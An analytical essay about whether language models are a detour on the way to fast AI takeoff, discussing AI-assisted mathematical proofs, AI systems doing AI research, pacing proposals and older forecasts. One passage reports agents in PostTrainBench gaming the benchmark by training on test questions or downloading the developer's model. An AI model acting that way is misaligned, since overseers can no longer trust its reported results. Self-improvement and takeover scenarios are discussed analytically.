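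Other methods let a model keep learning after deployment. Cursor has used reinforcement learning on users' sessions to update its coding model as often as every five hours. That model learns from results as well as documents, with the kind of selection that Byrnes says the box needs. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only the parts of a special memory that new data activates most, and the model forgets less than it does with ordinary fine-tuning or adapters. Neither method has yet produced a long series of discoveries in which each depends on the one before.

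### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes wrote in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, were not coming up with useful new conceptual frames. The results of that autumn are the most serious test of this claim so far. One of them solved the problem that Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of one whose solution money might not buy.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function can equal zero. The locations of these zeros limit how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187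 files passed his checks. Within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the hypothesis so soon. Claude had tried the problem that summer at Anthropic's request and failed, though the attempt led to a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

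The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the problem. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, the method constructs an auxiliary function that equals zero at all of them, and does so m times over, which means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. If the function can have at most d zeros, counted with these repetitions, and there are N points, then

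mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

A larger m gives a tighter limit, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so it was unclear what "m times over" could mean for primes. Alpöge had found a simplified problem in which two very different ideas, one of them new, worked together. This led him and Claude to try chaining theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, so that each lift would serve as one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for the primes up to X, which means about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, partly in a field he didn't know well.

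Most of the proof's components are long-established parts of number theory. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and a type of bound from Iwasawa theory. The proof connects these in a new way. Tao had said in March that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated, and on present evidence the proof looks like a new connection. It may also contain a new concept that others can use elsewhere, but Williams reports that it is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

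Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 against the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Few human experts would have considered the move, but it turned out to be very good. The comparison suits premise 2 particularly well because that version of AlphaGo, unlike its successor AlphaZero, began by imitating human games and then surpassed them through reinforcement learning and search.

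### Three more results from the same month

On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected it to be 2. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations by a factor of about five, ignoring constants.

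This is a problem for the view that a model can only give back what people have written, since much of that writing pointed to a different answer. The lower bound may also be the best candidate for a new idea, because nobody had shown that any exponent above 2 was necessary. But a surprising theorem can be proved with familiar tools, so the surprise alone doesn't show that the proof needed new concepts.

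The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a large body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it using a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. If they understood it within weeks, the proof probably doesn't depend on many layers of unfamiliar concepts.

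On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm doesn't break the American encryption standards, but expected the attack to improve. The panel was judging the danger to existing systems, so its finding is weak evidence about whether the ideas are new.

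Three of the four results, including the Riemann hypothesis, came from Anthropic's language models, and Pachocki credits OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs to models with strong pretraining. None of the four came from a system that started without human examples, as AlphaZero did.

### New theorems and new concepts

Premise 2 is false as it stands, at least for mathematics. Systems first trained to predict human text have proved theorems that generations of specialists could not. Crediting reinforcement learning for these proofs would defend premise 2 but weaken premise 1, because imitation would no longer explain what the best models can do.

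Byrnes's narrower claim, that language models can't keep building new concepts on top of other new ones, hasn't been refuted but looks less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the proof's timeline from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. For about six weeks, ideas that didn't exist during Claude's pretraining led to further new ideas. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during that time, as they normally do in use, it worked with all these ideas from its context window, which is close to what Byrnes had told Shapira a model couldn't do. However, Alpöge chose the direction and could carry ideas from one session to the next, and Claude already knew the theory of theta lifts.

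Byrnes also points out that AI systems for mathematics often use Lean to check proofs, while people did mathematics for millennia without it. But the sealed box could contain a copy of Lean. Models inside could then reject false proofs for as long as the box stayed closed, which would remove one of the ways he expected errors to pile up. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. But Williams mentions the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

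Lean provides no way to judge which definitions are worth having or which questions are worth asking. People posed all four of the autumn's problems and had long considered them important. In the box, the models would have to choose definitions and questions themselves, and choose well enough that each century's work could build on the last. They would also have to make progress in philosophy, or in the design of institutions, where no program can check the answer.

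A small version of the test is now practical for mathematics. Researchers could leave a group of models alone for a few months with Lean and a mathematical library, but no list of problems. Mathematicians could then judge whether the models had invented definitions worth adopting, and whether their later theorems depended on their earlier inventions. If the models mostly produced variations on the library's contents, Byrnes would have better evidence than he has now.

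## Language models that help train language models

In AI research, as in mathematics, a program can check much of the work. If someone changes how a model learns, tests soon show whether the model got better. Language models should therefore be useful for AI research, which matters for premise 3, that fast takeoff is about goal-directed agents that go beyond human examples. In Yudkowsky's older account, such an agent takes off by improving itself, and the detour view assumes that the self-improving agent will be a different kind of system from a language model. Byrnes relies on this assumption less than others do, because the takeoff he describes doesn't need self-improvement.

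In a complete loop, a model would decide what to try, write the code, run the experiments and use the results to produce a better model, which would then do the same. No language model does all of this without people, but language models have done more and more of it since 2022.

### Writing training data and grades

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford presented STaR, a method that trains a model on its own reasoning. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When GPT-J got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, then repeated the process with the improved model until its scores stopped rising.

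GPT-J was trained in a real loop, in which each version of the model wrote training material for the next, but it stopped improving after a number of rounds. It reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training to give the answer directly. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after the ordinary training.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, published later that year, let a model do some of the grading too. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, following a list of 16 principles. It then compared pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. It had also written about 140,000 of the 183,000 harmful requests. People wrote the principles and still rated the answers for helpfulness, so they still set the goals of the training.

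### Improving training code and chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, helped with the infrastructure used to train language models. It keeps a collection of candidate programs for a task. Gemini, Google's language model, suggests changes to them, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. It also simplified a circuit in an upcoming version of Google's AI chip. In the clearest case of self-improvement, it sped up a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip) used to train Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini, so Gemini had helped make its later versions slightly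 cheaper to train. DeepMind described such gains as moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

Models have since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the test gives no reason to expect a similar gain in a real training run. The multiples are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

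### Running training experiments unaided

In both cases, people had already turned the problem into a program with a score. PostTrainBench, a test by researchers in Tübingen, leaves more of the work to the agent. It gives the agent a small base model, one data-centre chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. The agent has to find or create training data, write the code, run it and decide what to try next.

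In results from early 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score of the models it trained from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' post-trained versions of those models averaged 51.1%. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version, but Google wanted a good general assistant, while the agent had only one benchmark to improve. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading the developer's finished model.

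Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or around $22 an hour.

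The agents, which were language models, proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size. The agents also spent far more hours on the problem than two people work in a week. Still, they carried out a fair amount of the loop in which AI systems improve AI systems.

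### Doing a share of a laboratory's research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

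A randomised trial from early 2025 gives good reason to discount such estimates. METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial instead took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less.

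Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The follow-up also probably underestimates the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that measuring the effect would require a different kind of experiment. There is still no controlled trial of the agents that AI companies were using by the autumn of 2026.

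OpenAI reported that in September 2026 its research staff's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and according to Udinmwen, the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

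People still provided much of the direction. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, so the figure of 3.1 days measures how much the agents were used, not how much they produced.

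OpenAI published a second set of charts in November. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers' token use had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against an estimate that AI has nearly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and should have had a similar effect at OpenAI.

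Experiments vary in how much they reveal, and better planning could make each one more useful. But if agents write far more code and researchers run hardly any more experiments, something other than writing code must be limiting the research.

### Why a loop can be real and still gradual

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the total gain. If f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

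overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents can do 80 days of the work 20 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 4, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 24 days, a speed-up of about 4.2 times. If the agents worked 52 times faster instead of 20, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 4.6 times.

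| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Overall speed-up if AI does it 20 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | no limit |

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of that time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than about 5%. Similarly, if writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would become about 1.8 times faster.

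Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Claude now also reviews every change, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and names computing power as another limit. If a laboratory's chips are already in constant use, faster programming mostly lengthens the queue for them. The agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

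The formula gives the speed-up at one moment. Whether the loop then accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Without help from AI, the fourth generation would take about 40 months. If each new model makes research 1.5 times faster, every generation takes 12 months. Progress then looks steady even though the models contribute a great deal to their successors.

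If each model instead makes research twice as fast, the first four generations take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. Continued forever, the series adds up to only 48 months, so this loop does run away. But people would first see the gaps get shorter for almost three years. Yudkowsky was right that only an exact balance keeps such a process steady, but that doesn't determine how quickly it leaves the balance, and training runs and chip factories have long delays of their own.

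The table also gives a reason to doubt that the whole process would be gradual. Raising the agents' share of the work from 50% to 80% roughly doubles the overall speed-up, while raising it from 90% to 100% nearly triples it. A laboratory could see moderate gains for years and then a much larger one when agents took over the last tasks that had needed people. So a fast takeoff could come from the language-model loop too, and measurements of that loop would be the obvious place to look for it.

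Amodei thinks the acceleration has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He can see evidence inside Anthropic that outsiders can't, but the public figures don't separate the effect of AI's help from the effects of more chips and money.

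### The comparison with PyTorch

*Foom & Doom 1* has two replies to people who expect language-model agents to discover the next paradigm and therefore see its arrival as part of one continuous process of AI doing AI research. The first is that language models will probably help, but only as research tools always have. Byrnes's examples are Google, the preprint server arXiv and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. PyTorch automatically works out how to adjust a network's weights, which researchers once had to program themselves. The field would have moved more slowly without it, but nobody would say that PyTorch did the research.

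By 2026 this was no longer a good description of what language models do in AI laboratories. Over 800 hours, Anthropic's agents suggested hypotheses and abandoned experiments that weren't working, neither of which PyTorch does. The tools also improve differently. Researchers used PyTorch to build better models, but for years those models didn't give them a better PyTorch. A language model is both the product and the tool, so each improvement goes straight back into the research. That feedback is why self-improvement was important to fast takeoff.

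The comparison holds up better for choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

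Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can produce the judgement to choose good problems. It describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, where progress stalls until someone finds a replacement for the transformer. It mainly answers that AI rarely advances through such ideas, which arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and models now do this kind of work very well. This is a strong argument about improving language models, but Byrnes is talking about one of the rare ideas. None of the 2026 evidence shows an agent finding a new kind of learning algorithm. The agents have done best where people could define success in advance, which is hard to do for an idea nobody has had.

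Even so, Byrnes's own estimates suggest that agents could be unusually useful in the search. He thinks the missing algorithm would run on a single gaming chip, and that finding it will involve researchers "playing with toy models". If so, a shortage of chips would hold back this research much less than it holds back work on large language models. In PostTrainBench, agents already run training experiments on one chip for ten hours. A laboratory could have thousands of agents try odd learning algorithms at that scale, and even agents with poor judgement might find something in so many attempts. But they would still have to recognise a promising failure, and the tests of judgement suggest they are bad at that.

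Byrnes's second reply is that even if language models find the new paradigm by themselves, "I'm just not sure I even care." He considers the period before the discovery a lesser problem, which most safety researchers are already working on, and he wants to discuss the dangerous period that begins afterwards.

This focus is reasonable for someone worried about the new AI's goals, since scheming and deception could be much worse in the new kind of system, whoever discovered it. But it gives up part of the claim about takeoff speed. If language-model agents find the new paradigm, progress in language models helps determine when takeoff starts. It also affects who leads, since the companies with the most agents would be likely to find it first, rather than a small team.

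Agents could also shorten the takeoff. Byrnes expects the last stretch to need at most 30 person-years of research. A thousand agents that each worked as well and as fast as a person would do that in about 11 days if they could divide the work perfectly. Even though they couldn't, they might still shorten a year or two to months. His second reply therefore allows for a faster takeoff than he predicts, and makes it harder to argue that we can learn little about takeoff from progress in language models.

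### Which loop the pacing proposals would slow

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, and didn't call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who signed the statement, expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, within a few years, based on internal results (Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*).

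*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei called this "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

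The wait may not achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model of takeoff from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August. New security rules cut the computing power for one line of reinforcement learning experiments on its strongest models by 59%, but experiments on other models offset about 85% of the reduction.

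Critics who want much more than a wait have the same loop in mind. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. None of these people treats language models as a detour, and those who work with the systems every day evidently believe that self-improvement could come from them. Their agreement doesn't prove that the loop will become dangerous, and the heads of AI companies may have commercial reasons to favour certain rules.

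Byrnes expects measures of this kind to miss the main danger. He thinks campaigns to slow AI focus far too much on language models, and that researchers trying to replace these models can present their own work as the safer alternative. A wait after each frontier training run would slow a university group with ten chips only if its members relied on the newest language models for their research, in which case the models would matter to takeoff.

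## What fast-takeoff proponents said about language models before and after GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The claim that a system trained on text would not become generally intelligent was a prediction only if it was made before then, because later writers had already seen what such a system could do. People who expected a fast takeoff wrote a great deal before 2020, and some of it implies a low opinion of learning from human text, but an explicit prediction of this kind is much harder to find.

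### Why dated texts matter

People's memories of these years are less reliable than what they wrote at the time. In *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, Bouchard (2023) recalled a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks were the "royal road" to general AI. Bouchard also thought Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules and logic, but remembered this less clearly. In the comments under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Bouchard stated without qualification that Yudkowsky had still favoured symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016.

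Another commenter said this was made up. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that good old-fashioned AI, the usual name for such systems, would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer as big as the moon. In January 2026 Bouchard reread the old Facebook comments, from around 2016 to 2018, and found that the recollection had got important details wrong. Bouchard then added a correction and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable. Other people who remember always thinking language models were a dead end, or always expecting them to work, could be making the same mistake, and few of them check their memories this carefully.

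### The 2008 debate

Hanson, who argued against fast takeoff, made the clearest early prediction against learning from text. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, as logical statements. Hanson admired Cyc and expected AI systems to be able to use its database well before they could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models later learned to use ordinary writing without Cyc.

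Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, for reasons that would also make someone suspicious of a system that learns from text. "Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements", he wrote, and he thought this was even more true of AIs than of people. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, while Cyc would be left with a little mathematics. This test is an odd one for a language model, which already receives its tokens as arbitrary numbers. The model would learn just as much if developers shuffled those numbers before training.

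In the same debate, he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. He also thought that a good enough architecture could do without much of the knowledge civilization has accumulated. Both views imply that AI wouldn't depend mainly on large networks trained on human text, but neither is a forecast about such systems.

His remarks about neural networks don't settle much either. In 2008 he wrote that they had been "failing" for 30 years and that he was "no fan of neurons". He was partly mocking people who still marketed an old idea as a revolution, and his remark about the moon shows that he expected no more from the main rival. In 2021 Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before it became general. He answered "not especially that come to mind" and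 added that his model of the future didn't usually yield such predictions.

### Tools, go and a test of pronouns, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps works out a route, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work the same way. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't safely follow the plans of a powerful enough tool, because they couldn't foresee all the consequences. They were arguing about software that calculates which action would best achieve some aim, and a system that learns to continue text doesn't fit that description very well.

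In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers would turn tools into agents anyway, since agents are more useful and can learn more by choosing what to do next. Companies later did this with language models, although he wasn't writing about them. His argument counts against premise 4.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a much better example of the kind of AI he had in mind. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) emphasised that the program used no human games and became superhuman after three days of playing itself. He wrote that his case for fast takeoff had mostly been about self-improvement, but that computer go went from below professional level to far above it in two years without it. In a related comment, he took the result as confirmation that "our accumulated skills are crap".

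This is probably his strongest pre-2020 remark against learning from people. If centuries of human go were worth less than three days of self-play, an AI that starts from human writing would seem to be taking a detour. But the essay's other lesson, that a simple architecture can beat complicated ones, suits language models well. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, commented under the essay that much of it could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had beaten specialised programs with a simple design and a lot of computing power.

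The same month, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that no event would serve as a fire alarm for general AI by making it socially acceptable for everyone to worry. He used one of his examples to warn against being too sure of what AI couldn't do with language. A conference panellist had felt confident that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas within two years. These are puzzles about pronouns, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs soon got better at them, and Yudkowsky suggested that the panellist might be feeling more nervous. GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, and another model pretrained on text reached about 90% later that year.

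### Imitating humans, 2018

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of Paul Christiano comes closest to the detour view. Christiano wanted to build a safe AI by combining many copies of a system trained to imitate a thoughtful person. A reader named Eli summarised Yudkowsky's answer as a dilemma. If the copies imitate the person very exactly, they need an enormous amount of computation and must already be superintelligent, because exact imitation is so hard. If they imitate the person less exactly, they may not be very intelligent.

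Yudkowsky thought it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to preserve properties such as being smart and a good person. Language models have since become useful while imitating people only inexactly, and one critic wrote that this makes his view look much worse than it did in 2018.

The critique implies that capable imitators are hard to build, so nobody should expect them soon. It doesn't support premise 2's limit on what imitators can do. The dilemma suggests nearly the opposite, since Yudkowsky argues that an exact imitator would have to be smarter than the people it imitates. He made the same argument about GPT-4 five years later, so he held this part of his view before GPT-3.

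Some people had also argued for years that imitators could be dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced enough imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They trace the earliest to Yudkowsky in 2008, and others to Christiano in 2016 and to two papers from 2019. Anyone who makes such an argument must think that an imitator could become extremely capable, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2, but they needn't think that anyone will build such an imitator.

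### GPT-2 and Byrnes in 2019

GPT-2 divided people who followed AI closely. In February 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, who was worried about AI risk, described it as a step towards general intelligence. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it had picked up some ability to translate and summarise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in January 2020. He gave GPT-2 a prompt saying that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and hadn't picked them up, then asking where they were, and the output placed them at his mother's house. He argued that learning to predict text was not giving such systems an understanding of the world, and that researchers should invest in other approaches. This was close to an explicit prediction, four months before GPT-3, but Marcus, like Hanson, was not a proponent of fast takeoff.

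Some insiders were more hopeful about language. Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018 and remembered Christiano being optimistic about it then, though Ngo didn't know how far the work on GPT-2 had got.

In "Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety" (August 2019), Byrnes treated self-supervised learning as a plausible route to general AI and considered how safe the result might be. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its own data, as a language model does in pretraining. Byrnes wasn't writing only about text or about GPT-2's architecture. He now defends the detour view in more detail than anyone else, but nine months before GPT-3 he took seriously an approach closely related to the one he now rejects.

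| Date | Who | What it implies for systems trained on text | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson | AI will use hand-coded knowledge well before ordinary writing | Explicit prediction, by an opponent of fast takeoff |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Repeating English statements isn't knowledge, and architecture matters more than content | Remark that implies doubt |
| 2008–2015 | Yudkowsky | He later recalled no particular forecasts of AI's abilities before general AI | Silence, by his own account |
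| 2012 | Karnofsky and Yudkowsky | Little, since they were discussing software that calculates plans | Concerns another kind of system |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky, on AlphaGo Zero | Human examples are dispensable | Remark that implies doubt |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky, on fire alarms | Confident limits on progress in language may soon fail | Remark that points the other way |
| 2018 | Yudkowsky, on Christiano | Imitating smart people well is very hard | Remark that implies doubt |
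| 2019 | Byrnes | Learning by prediction may lead to general AI | Points the other way |
| January 2020 | Marcus | Prediction from text isn't producing understanding | Nearly explicit, by a sceptic of current AI |

None of the fast-takeoff proponents in the table explicitly predicted that text-trained models would fall short of general AI. Someone may have done so in a forum thread or a private conversation, but the best-known texts contain only hints, some of which suggest the opposite.

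### After GPT-3, before working agents

Byrnes expressed his doubts in response to GPT-3, soon after it appeared and more than two years before ChatGPT. "Can you get AGI from a Transformer?" (July 2020) compared the calculations a Transformer performs with those he thought general intelligence required. He found important differences and doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough.

By 2022 he already held nearly all of his present view. In a forum comment that year, he predicted that general AI would come from reinforcement learning with a model of the world, somewhat as in the brain. He expected language models to become more impressive without changing the situation much. He thought that once the reinforcement learning approach was attracting a large share of the field's attention and money, an AI that could destroy the world might take a couple of years, or no time at all, and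 that ten years was implausibly long. He gave almost the same estimate in 2025, so he didn't invent it to explain away ChatGPT or the coding agents.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that people would instead turn language models into "agentic reasoners" by refining chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers at Google had shown in January 2022 that this made large models much better at arithmetic and logic problems. The commenter added that future advances in reinforcement learning would be easier to use to improve this reasoning than to make a new approach competitive. The forecast was good, since companies now build their agents on models trained in roughly this way.

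Kokotajlo had published something similar in August 2021, in a year-by-year story about the future up to 2026. In his story, programmers write software that repeatedly prompts language models and combines the results, and companies try to build assistants that can browse the web and buy things for their users. He expected the first prototypes to work badly. AutoGPT, released in 2023, fitted this description well.

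In November 2021, MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes, and up to $1 million more for a larger dataset, to people who would write interactive stories annotated with the narrator's thoughts. It wanted to train language models to show their thinking so that people could understand it better, and noted that this might also make the models more capable. The offer suggests that MIRI was not sure language models were irrelevant to dangerous AI.

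Yudkowsky was pessimistic about the method in his forecasts from this period, but he didn't dismiss it. He told Ngo he didn't believe that one could simply extend GPT-3's design to 3 × 10^14 parameters, train it on 10^13 samples and get human-equivalent performance. Such a model would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Developers have since trained models on that much text, but they haven't publicly tested his claim with a model near that size.

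Yudkowsky made a more testable claim when Ngo asked how good such systems could get at scientific research without much general intelligence. He suspected that their limits lay below the level of a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. The Claude agents that proposed and tested their own hypotheses in April 2026 had clearly passed that level. Yudkowsky could reply that systems this good at research must have acquired some general intelligence, but that would mean training on text had taken them further than he expected. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had already passed the point he had thought the approach would reach.

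Yudkowsky also used language models to argue for sudden progress. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he remarked that one could see many abilities "simultaneously click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and Christiano disagreed about how smooth the history of AI was, but both treated language models as part of that history, whereas the detour view would have made them a side issue. Gwern Branwen went further in a 2022 short story, in which a large trained model comes across writing about a rogue AI, begins to act as that AI would, and takes over the world.

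### The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that could be settled before the end of the world. They chose the question of whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal there in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days.

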